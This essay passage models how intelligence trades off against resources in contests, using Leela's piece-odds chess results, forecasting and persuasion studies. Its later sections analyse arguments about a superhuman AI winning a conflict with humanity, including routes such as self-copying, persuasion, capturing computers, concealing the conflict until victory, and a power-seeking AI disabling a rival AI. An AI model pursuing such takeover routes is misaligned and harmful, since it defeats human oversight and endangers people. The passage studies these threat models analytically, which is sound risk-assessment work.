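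Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots on his home computers, recalls in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the project started when a member of the Leela team suggested using "contempt", a setting that makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Volunteers later trained neural networks for particular handicaps, but Leela's search still modelled too strong an opponent. Leela explores a tree of possible continuations one position, or node, at a time, and spends more of its search on moves that turn out well. It does this for the opponent's moves as well as its own. The longer it searches, the better the imaginary opponent plays, until the search has refuted every trap that might have worked on a person.

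Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, modified how the search chooses the opponent's moves. After a set number of visits to a position, it draws the opponent's replies at random, in the proportions in which it had tried them up to that point. The simulated opponent therefore stays fallible, while the search's own moves keep improving with more search. Joshi compared the modified search with the original at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

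| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with a fallible opponent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With the new search, the odds of winning rise roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.4 over both steps. With ordinary search, they rise at first and then fall, so the exponent is negative between 800 and 20,000 nodes. At 20,000 nodes, the odds of winning are 13 times higher with the new search than with ordinary search, a gain of about 450 Elo points. Against people online, the gain was smaller, around 150 points.

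When Joshi had both sides play ordinary chess using the method that assumes a weak opponent, fewer games were drawn, because each side played moves that a good opponent could punish. But some of what the odds bots do would work against anybody. Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues for avoiding even trades when behind, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. For the same reason, the player who is ahead should seek even trades, which is titotal's trading strategy.

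### Results against people

At first, Leela could not reliably beat a strong grandmaster when it started without a knight. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, it lost a match of rapid and blitz games to David Navara 3–7 in March 2024, before it had a system designed for odds games. With such a system, it later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5.

Long games were harder for Leela. In January 2025 it gave knight odds to Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced the match as the first such exhibition at a classical time limit. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly. He won 4.5–3.5, and VnExpress reports that he won the first two games by reaching closed positions, a long-standing weakness of chess engines.

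A month later the bots switched to Joshi's search. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played 16 games against Leela at knight odds, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He won one, drew two and lost 13. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 percent in 80 games without a win. Kaufman thought rook odds would be about right for Nakamura at that speed, but Nakamura lost the rook-odds match 9.5–4.5. Going from knight to rook odds was worth roughly 200 Elo points to him, though the samples are small and Leela had faster hardware in the second match.

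The best evidence from slow games is an event on 29 November 2025, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela again played at blitz speed, running up to 12 games at once on one home computer. In 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. Against the titled players alone, it was 2417. Most players were aged between 12 and 23, when ratings tend to lag behind strength, so both performance ratings are probably a little low.

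Leela played blitz at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem.

The bots' operators have estimated the rating a person needs to score evenly at several handicaps. The two columns below use different scales, and Lichess ratings are a few hundred points higher than FIDE ratings at this level.

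| Leela plays without | Blitz, 5 minutes plus 3 seconds per move (Lichess rating, March 2025) | Classical (FIDE rating, late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| The queen | 2550 | No estimate |
| Two knights | No estimate | About 2000 |
| A rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| A knight | 3200 | 2600 |

The classical figures for one and two knights come from a handful of games, but the direction of change over time is clear. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* introduced the queen-odds bot and put its performance at around 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale.

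A separate bot, LeelaPieceOdds, plays at larger handicaps. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots its results by opponent rating and time limit at 14 handicaps, up to the loss of the queen and both rooks. The author thinks the data overstate the bot's strength. People who start winning get bored and stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Opponents unconsciously match Leela's fast pace. Some resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. One person played more than a thousand games, enough to distort the results for a whole rating band. Correcting for all this might lower the bot's apparent rating by a couple of hundred points.

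Prize money removes some of these biases. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then relaxed the time limit from three minutes per game to three minutes plus one second per move. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters, the title below grandmaster, still failed. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, then won by 20 to 14 despite a losing record on his first day. A second challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight, opened on 21 March at three minutes per game. Kaufman expected that only another player of about Xiong's strength could win it.

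### Where the advantage comes from

These results rule out the model in which intelligence only raises decisiveness, r, because under that model Leela would never break even when a rook down. Leela does break even at some handicap, and that handicap shrinks as the human gets stronger, as it should if intelligence multiplies effort. Against a 2400 player in a classical game, Leela's 34 points of material match the human's 39, so its multiplier m is about 1.15. Against a 2600 player, m is about 1.08.

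Those multipliers look trivial because r is enormous in chess when points are the resource. titotal quotes Kaufman's older estimates of what a knight is worth in Elo, and the ratio form converts each into a value of r:

| Weaker player | What a knight is worth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Average eight-year-old | 50 points | 4 |
| Rated 1100 | 300 points | 22 |
| Rated 1800 | 600 points | 43 |
| International Master | 1,000 points | 72 |

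Beginners lose pieces so often that a one-knight advantage hardly matters, but a master rarely gives that advantage back. So skill raises r as well as m in chess, and a model with a fixed exponent would mispredict grandmasters' games if it were fitted to children's. This also explains the puzzling results titotal reports in his essay. As a child he often lost to his father at queen odds, but as an adult he beat Stockfish, a far better player than his father, nine times in ten.

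With a large handicap, Leela's multiplier has to come mostly from the opponent's mistakes, because a rook-down position is lost against perfect play. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97 percent on Lichess's accuracy measure, which tracks how closely a player's moves match an engine's, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. The winners found ways to simplify the game, while the losers usually overlooked something in a complicated position. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, says that humans lose partly by blundering and partly by being gradually outplayed, but that a loss at full queen odds usually requires a fairly obvious blunder.

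The human's error rate limits what Leela can gain this way, but Leela raises that limit by making people err more often. Suppose a person makes a serious mistake on 1 percent of moves and can win only by making none. In a 40-move game, the chance of a win is 67 percent. If Leela prolongs the game to 70 moves, about the length people needed to beat it in the queen-for-knight challenge, the chance falls to 50 percent. If the positions are also complicated enough to double the error rate, it falls to 24 percent. Complications add variance, which usually helps a trailing side, but they help Leela further because most of the extra mistakes are the human's.

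### Thinking time as a resource

One of Kaufman's critics objects that blitz results prove nothing, because anyone can overlook a simple move in a three-minute game. Kaufman concedes that a performance rating earned in blitz would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. This drop does less to undermine the blitz results if thinking time counts as one of the human's resources. Leela plays at about the same speed either way, so a longer game shifts the resource ratio toward the human without changing Leela's skill.

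The rook-odds results allow a rough estimate of the exponent. Over 60 moves, a player has 5 minutes at three minutes plus two seconds per move, and 120 minutes, or 24 times as much, at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela performed 588 rating points worse in the longer games, which is about 430 points for each tenfold increase in the human's time. That makes the exponent about 1.07, so doubling a person's thinking time roughly halves Leela's odds of winning. The estimate compares top grandmasters with much weaker players on two different rating scales, and could easily be off by a quarter.

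The exponent can be compared with a forecast, however. Kaufman guessed that 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move would make knight odds about even for Nakamura. In the shorter games, Nakamura's score put him about 340 rating points behind. The longer limit gives him three times as much time, which at this exponent would make up only about 200 points. He would need about half an hour per game to make up the full 340. But that estimate is based on only 16 games, so Kaufman may still be right.

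### Two engines with the same rating

In ordinary chess, Stockfish and Leela are about equally strong. Playing without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games in ten to a player rated about 1100, while Leela scores evenly against opponents with Lichess blitz ratings of around 2550. The time limits differ and Lichess ratings are higher than FIDE ratings, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. An Elo rating from games with equal material therefore doesn't determine how much material a player can do without.

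Joshi's table is better-controlled evidence for the same point. More search makes ordinary Leela stronger in normal chess, but beyond 800 nodes it makes the same program weaker at queen odds. If intelligence entered the contest as a single number, m, the same change could not help in one setting and hurt in the other. The model must also include, at a minimum, how closely the opponent assumed in the engine's search resembles the actual one. A multiplier that depends on this resemblance describes a pair of players, so it can change when either player is replaced.

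The amount of material that skill can replace can also change as the opponent learns. The odds networks trained against programs that imitate people in general, so they don't adapt to an individual opponent who is learning to beat them. Xiong said that earlier practice against the queen-odds bot had helped him. An amateur who replied to Kaufman's post about the Nakamura match said he had played 14 blitz games at rook odds and drawn five, several by locking the position and shuffling his king back and forth. Leela would have had a better record against people who played it only once.

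titotal's general claim survives all this, since some handicap still beats every version of Leela. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life beat the bot on his tenth attempt or so when it lacked both knights and both bishops. With so few pieces left, it had too little to set traps with. What didn't survive was queen odds as the example. An amateur's extra queen was enough against an engine that expected perfect replies, and would probably not be enough against one designed to exploit him.

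### Limits of the chess analogy

Intelligence counts for less in chess than in a real conflict, for several reasons. Both chess players see the whole board, the rules never change, and neither side can acquire new resources except by promoting a pawn. A real conflict allows secrets, inventions, alliances and betrayal, all of which titotal says favour the more intelligent side. Speed matters little when players alternate moves, whereas the faster side in a war could act many times before the other responded. There is also a limit to how well chess can be played. Once Leela finds the best practical chance in a position, more intelligence can't find a better one, and its opponent already knows which moves are possible.

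Chess also doesn't allow one side to conceal that a game has begun. A reader of titotal's essay objected that a superintelligence would not let people discover the conflict until it had secured victory. If so, an early war against an outgunned AI is the wrong scenario to start from. The objection assumes that the AI becomes capable of such concealment before it does anything that gives it away, and chess results can't support or refute that assumption.

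Chess also favours the engine in other ways. The odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their training drew on programs built from huge records of human play. No such records exist for a kind of conflict that has never happened. An engine can also test a plan exactly, because it knows all the rules. Its opponents, meanwhile, must play without an engine's help. The organisers restrict entry and watch for cheating because a mediocre player with a second engine could win easily, but people in a real conflict could use every AI they still controlled.

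The resource ratios in these experiments also range only from about 0.5 to 0.92. At the running case's ratio of 0.1, an engine would have fewer than four points of material, roughly a knight and a pawn, and even a beginner with a full set should usually survive. But points of material are not equivalent to soldiers or dollars. In Hwang's estimate for seventeenth-century battles, the exponent on troop numbers was 0.70, compared with an exponent on material of 43 for a knight given to an 1800 player. An army with 77 percent of its enemy's troops, the same ratio as queen odds, would have won about 45 percent of the time.

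## Checking an argument about superhuman AI for its hidden model

Few people who argue about superhuman AI write down a contest success function, but most of their arguments imply one. Five questions are usually enough to work out which:

1. What counts as a resource, and in what unit? The answer has to stay the same from the premises to the conclusion.
2. How likely is the AI to win with the same resources as its rival, with a tenth as many, and with none?
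3. Would the AI's advantage shrink if the rival made fewer mistakes?
4. Can the rival change its methods or use AI of its own?
5. Do both sides' resources stay fixed, or does intelligence help the AI acquire more?

The second question needs three resource ratios because different models can predict the same chance of winning at one of them. With r = 1, an AI with a tenth of its rival's resources has an even chance if it has either an effort multiplier of 10 or a head start worth 90 percent of the rival's resources. At equal resources, its chance is 91 percent with the multiplier and 66 percent with the head start. With no resources, its chance is zero with the multiplier and 47 percent with the head start.

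| What the argument implies | Where it puts intelligence |
|---|---|
| Enough extra resources on the other side would cancel the AI's advantage | An effort multiplier |
| The AI gains only from its rival's mistakes | A multiplier with a ceiling, from fewer errors or better allocation |
| Equal sides have equal chances, but the larger side wins more reliably | Decisiveness |
| The AI can win with no resources | A head start, or a resource missing from the list |
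| No amount of opposing resources would matter | Ideas the rival can't find or counter |
| The AI starts behind and overtakes its rival | Growth in resources |

### Finding better strategies

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, argues that an AI could win a conflict with humanity, just as humans would beat an equal number of chimpanzees. Similarly, although nobody can predict which moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will play against an amateur, anyone can predict that they will be better than the amateur's. The argument applies only where the space of possible strategies is large and complex, as it seems to be in the real world.

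Both examples assume equal resources, so they support a multiplier above 1 but don't show how large it is. The chimpanzee example also depends on the first question. If the resource is the number of individuals, the sides are equal. But people would bring weapons that earlier generations designed, and a modeller who counts weapons as resources would put humanity far ahead before anyone made a decision. An AI fighting humanity would start without those weapons.

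The condition about a large space of strategies turns the argument into a tournament of ideas, so the conclusion depends largely on whether people could find the same strategies as the AI. AISafety.info imagines an AI with more hacking ability than thousands of the best human hackers working for millennia, which is at least a million hacker-years. If people could find the same strategies more slowly, the AI's advantage is a huge effort multiplier. Titotal's point that some imbalances are too large for any skill to overcome then still holds, unless the AI finds strategies that people never would.

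A careful rival can limit either kind of advantage. Suppose a computer system has ten flaws, all equally easy to find, and an attack works only through a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. If each side finds one flaw, the defence holds one time in ten. If the defender finds and fixes all ten, the attacker gains nothing from even a million hacker-years of work. This limit matters less for methods such as deception, since nobody can list and fix every way of fooling people.

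AISafety.info lists several other ways an AI could win, including making money, persuading people, copying itself to other computers and developing weapons. The site suggests that the AI could chain these together and also pursue many at once. Pursuing more routes at once raises the AI's chance of success, while adding steps to a chain lowers it. If five independent routes each work 20 percent of the time, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one works. A chain of three steps that each work half the time succeeds only 12.5 percent of the time.

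Some of these routes change the resource ratio rather than the multiplier. An AI with 10 units against a rival's 100 would have to build 90 more to match it, but capture only 45, because each captured unit also reduces the rival's total. A modeller who adds captured computers to the AI's resources shouldn't also count them in its multiplier.

### When the rival is also an AI

The fourth question is harder for AISafety.info, whose article describes what the AI would do and says little about how anyone would respond. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a rival that can respond. They ask whether the first power-seeking AI could disable the second before it can defend itself, and in their model the attack succeeds if

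attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. Computing power, material resources and intelligence all affect the outcome by changing these times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the model as a deterministic contest success function, which becomes probabilistic once the times are uncertain. In one of their examples, an attack takes about 30 days, a defence takes about 3, and the lag is about 15. With standard deviations of 3, 1 and 3 days, the first AI succeeds 0.3 percent of the time.

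Now suppose both AIs become twice as fast, which halves the attack and defence times but doesn't change the lag or the standard deviations. The first AI's chance rises to 63 percent. Speeding up both sides equally would change nothing in the ratio form, but here it helps whoever moved first, because even a faster defender can't start work until it exists. (If faster AI also shortened the lag, the effect would be smaller.) So defenders need AI that arrives in time and works for them, not just AI that is eventually as good as the attacker's.

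### Advantages that accumulate

In many arguments, intelligence matters mostly because it brings in more resources. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies, one of which gets an early lead in advanced AI. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when its lead compounds until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

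The model tracks gaps in the quality of AI, in how widely each economy uses it, and in hardware. Wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and better AI spreads more widely. Meanwhile, the follower copies technology and catches up in adoption. When hardware isn't a constraint and AI doesn't directly accelerate its own improvement, the lead grows if

(gain in quality from use) × (gain in use from quality) > (decay of quality gap) × (decay of usage gap)

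In Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario, both gains are 0.9 and both gaps would otherwise decay at a rate of 0.2 a year. The lead grows because the product of the gains, 0.81, is greater than the product of the decay rates, 0.04. In the "scaling wall" scenario, the gains are 0.05 and 0.1 and both decay rates are 0.25. The product of the gains is then 0.005, which is less than the 0.0625 for the decay rates, so the follower catches up.

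Sytsma uses a hundredfold income gap after 20 years as a benchmark, which means growing about 26 percent faster each year. If side A in the running case grew that much faster than B, its resources would equal B's after 10 years and be ten times B's after 20. With r = 1 and m = 1 throughout, A's chance of winning would rise from 9 percent to 50 percent after 10 years and 91 percent after 20.

Between 39 and 62 percent of the simulated runs reached the hundredfold gap, depending on the length of the initial lead and how fast capital adjusts. About 20 percent of runs converged. These shares are weak evidence of how likely such a gap is, because they depend heavily on the range of one parameter, which measures how far a lead in AI quality directly speeds up further progress. In this model, a positive value is enough to make a lead grow. Sytsma drew the parameter uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so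 it was positive in about five runs in eight. Among the runs that reached the gap, it was positive in 96 percent.

The follower can respond, but how well the response works depends on what drives the lead. Sytsma tested a package of measures to slow the leader's research and expansion, starting when the income gap reached fivefold. The strongest version prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without the self-reinforcing term, but in only 12 percent with it.

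None of this gives the probability of winning a conflict. Sytsma says that the richer side may not be able to coerce the other. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under its owners' control. An uncontrolled AI that started with a tenth of the resources would have to grow for years, during which a much larger rival could stop it.

### A ceiling near human skill

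In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has little room to improve on people at some important tasks. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple tools. They reason that such events have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to that limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

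This is a ceiling on the multiplier for two tasks, not a general limit on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess and expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. Their argument claims both that randomness in the world limits everyone's accuracy, as environmental noise limits decisiveness, and that people are near that limit. The first claim doesn't establish the second, which is the only one that caps what an AI could gain.

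Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the fourth question is the strongest part of their argument. They compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. If both sides in the running case have a multiplier of 10, the multipliers cancel and A's chance returns to 9.1 percent. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. If war or business were like chess, humanity's protection would depend on having AI it could safely defer to.

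*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds an argument that doesn't rely on human skill: many limits on an AI's power are external to it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This makes intelligence a complement to inputs such as access and permission. An AI with a very high multiplier could then still have little power, provided it couldn't use its intelligence to get the missing inputs.

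### Forecasting since the prediction

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still outperformed AI models, and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The professionals also beat the bots in its spring tournament, which Metaculus says had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. But AIs took first, second and fifth place in the separate Metaculus Cup that summer, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The July essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI winning that Cup at 15 percent.

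A Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck plays a large part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. It also cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found AI and skilled human forecasters statistically indistinguishable. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* treats the forecasting and persuasion predictions as falsified or about to be. That is premature for forecasting, because AI has roughly matched the best people but not clearly outperformed them.

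In one respect, the results support the idea of a ceiling. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says AI can do a week's research in half an hour, which is about 80 times human speed if a week is 40 hours. Even with that advantage, AI has so far come close to only a tie with human forecasters. Either extra research soon stops improving forecasts, or the AI's speed is making up for worse judgment. In the second case, better judgment could still take it well past human level.

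A small advantage in accuracy can also lead to large gains. Suppose the best possible forecast for each of many events is 70 percent and people say 60. Measured by average squared error, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 and the people score 0.22, which is only slightly worse. Yet someone who bet a quarter of her money each time at the people's odds would typically have almost nine times as much after 100 bets, and after about 500 she could have turned $35 into $1.94 million.

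One of Preseen's developers did make that much from $35, in seven months of AI-assisted betting on the prediction market Kalshi. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of a typical result. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the developer said he couldn't repeat it, because his AI had taken the easy money and other people were entering the market with similar AIs. His gains came from other traders' mistakes, and they shrank as those mistakes became rarer.

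These contests also don't test the forecasts a strategist needs most, those of what will happen if she takes a particular action, so an AI could win the Metaculus Cup and still be a poor planner. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that researchers are still working on a better measure.

### Persuasion by AI and by experts

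The evidence on persuasion is clearer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with a wider range of experts in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in points, relative to a neutral chat.

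| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, with each lead measured within the same experiment. But the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

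The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, but when restricted it sent 55 words after about 92 seconds. The conclusion therefore depends on the first question, because the AI has a multiplier above 1 per conversation, but these results show no advantage per word. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. In practice AIs don't have to write slowly, so the advantage is real, but a person with an AI writing for them could presumably have it too.

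In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted a similar test because people often give to charity voluntarily, so their prediction about acting against self-interest remains untested. The results do count against any broader claim that skilled persuaders are near the limit of what is possible in a text conversation.

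Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a long campaign, the number of conversations might matter more than the quality of each one.

### Winning level and winning from behind

All these comparisons gave AI and people the same questions or similar opportunities to talk to someone. Like other equal matches, they don't show how the AI would do with a tenth of what the people had.

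The persuasion results show how widely the possible answers vary. For every group of human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a chance below 0.1 percent that a new member would be more effective on average than the AI. We can treat that as odds of 1,000 to 1 in the AI's favour when both sides hold the same number of conversations. If r = 1, the AI's multiplier m is 1,000, and it would still win 99 percent of the time with a tenth as many conversations as its opponent. But the AI moved opinions only about 1.55 times as far as the elite debaters did. If influence is that shift times the number of conversations, m is 1.55 and r has to be about 16 to produce the same odds. The AI would then have practically no chance with a tenth as many conversations.

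The second reading fits the measured effects better, although nobody has run the unequal version. An AI can hold many conversations at once, so it might seldom run short of them. It could still lack access to people, because messaging platforms may verify their users or block the AI.

### Forecasting with several models

Often nobody knows which model is right. A forecaster can then weight each model by the probability that it is right, and report each model's answer separately before averaging them. The weights below are invented for illustration, and r = 1 except in the decisiveness row.

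| Model | Weight | AI's chance with a tenth of the resources | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan the rival can't counter | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| A multiplier of 10 | 30% | 50% | 1.0% |
| A gain capped at m = 2 | 40% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Decisiveness of 2, no multiplier | 20% | 1.0% | 0.0001% |
| Weighted average | | 32% | 10.4% |

In the last column, the first model, which assumes that resources don't matter, supplies 10 of the 10.4 percentage points, so doubling its weight would nearly double the forecast. Someone who saw only "10 percent" might think the forecaster considers the AI weak, when the figure mostly reflects a one-in-ten chance that the AI is unstoppable. Two people who disagree about such a forecast should discuss the first model's weight before the size of the multiplier.

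The forecaster should average the chances of winning, not the multipliers. If m is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000, the chances in the running case are 9 and 99 percent, which average 54 percent. Putting the average multiplier of about 500 into the formula instead gives 98 percent.

An average across models can also mislead about repeated attempts, because whichever model is right is right for every attempt. Suppose the AI could try ten times, with fresh luck each time and no learning on either side. Calculating its chance of at least one success under each model and then averaging gives about 75 percent. Treating each attempt as an independent 32 percent chance gives 98 percent, which is too high.

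New evidence should change the weights. Suppose the AI wins ten contests out of ten at equal resources. This result was certain under the first model, had a 39 percent chance under the multiplier of 10, and had less than a 2 percent chance under the other two. By Bayes' rule, the first two models together now have 97 percent of the weight, and the forecast for the running case rises from 32 to 71 percent. But the AI has never competed with fewer resources than its rival, and the forecast is 71 percent partly because the list left out a multiplier of about 3.2 with r = 2. That model would have predicted the ten wins just as well as a multiplier of 10 with r = 1, but it gives the AI only a 9 percent chance in the running case.
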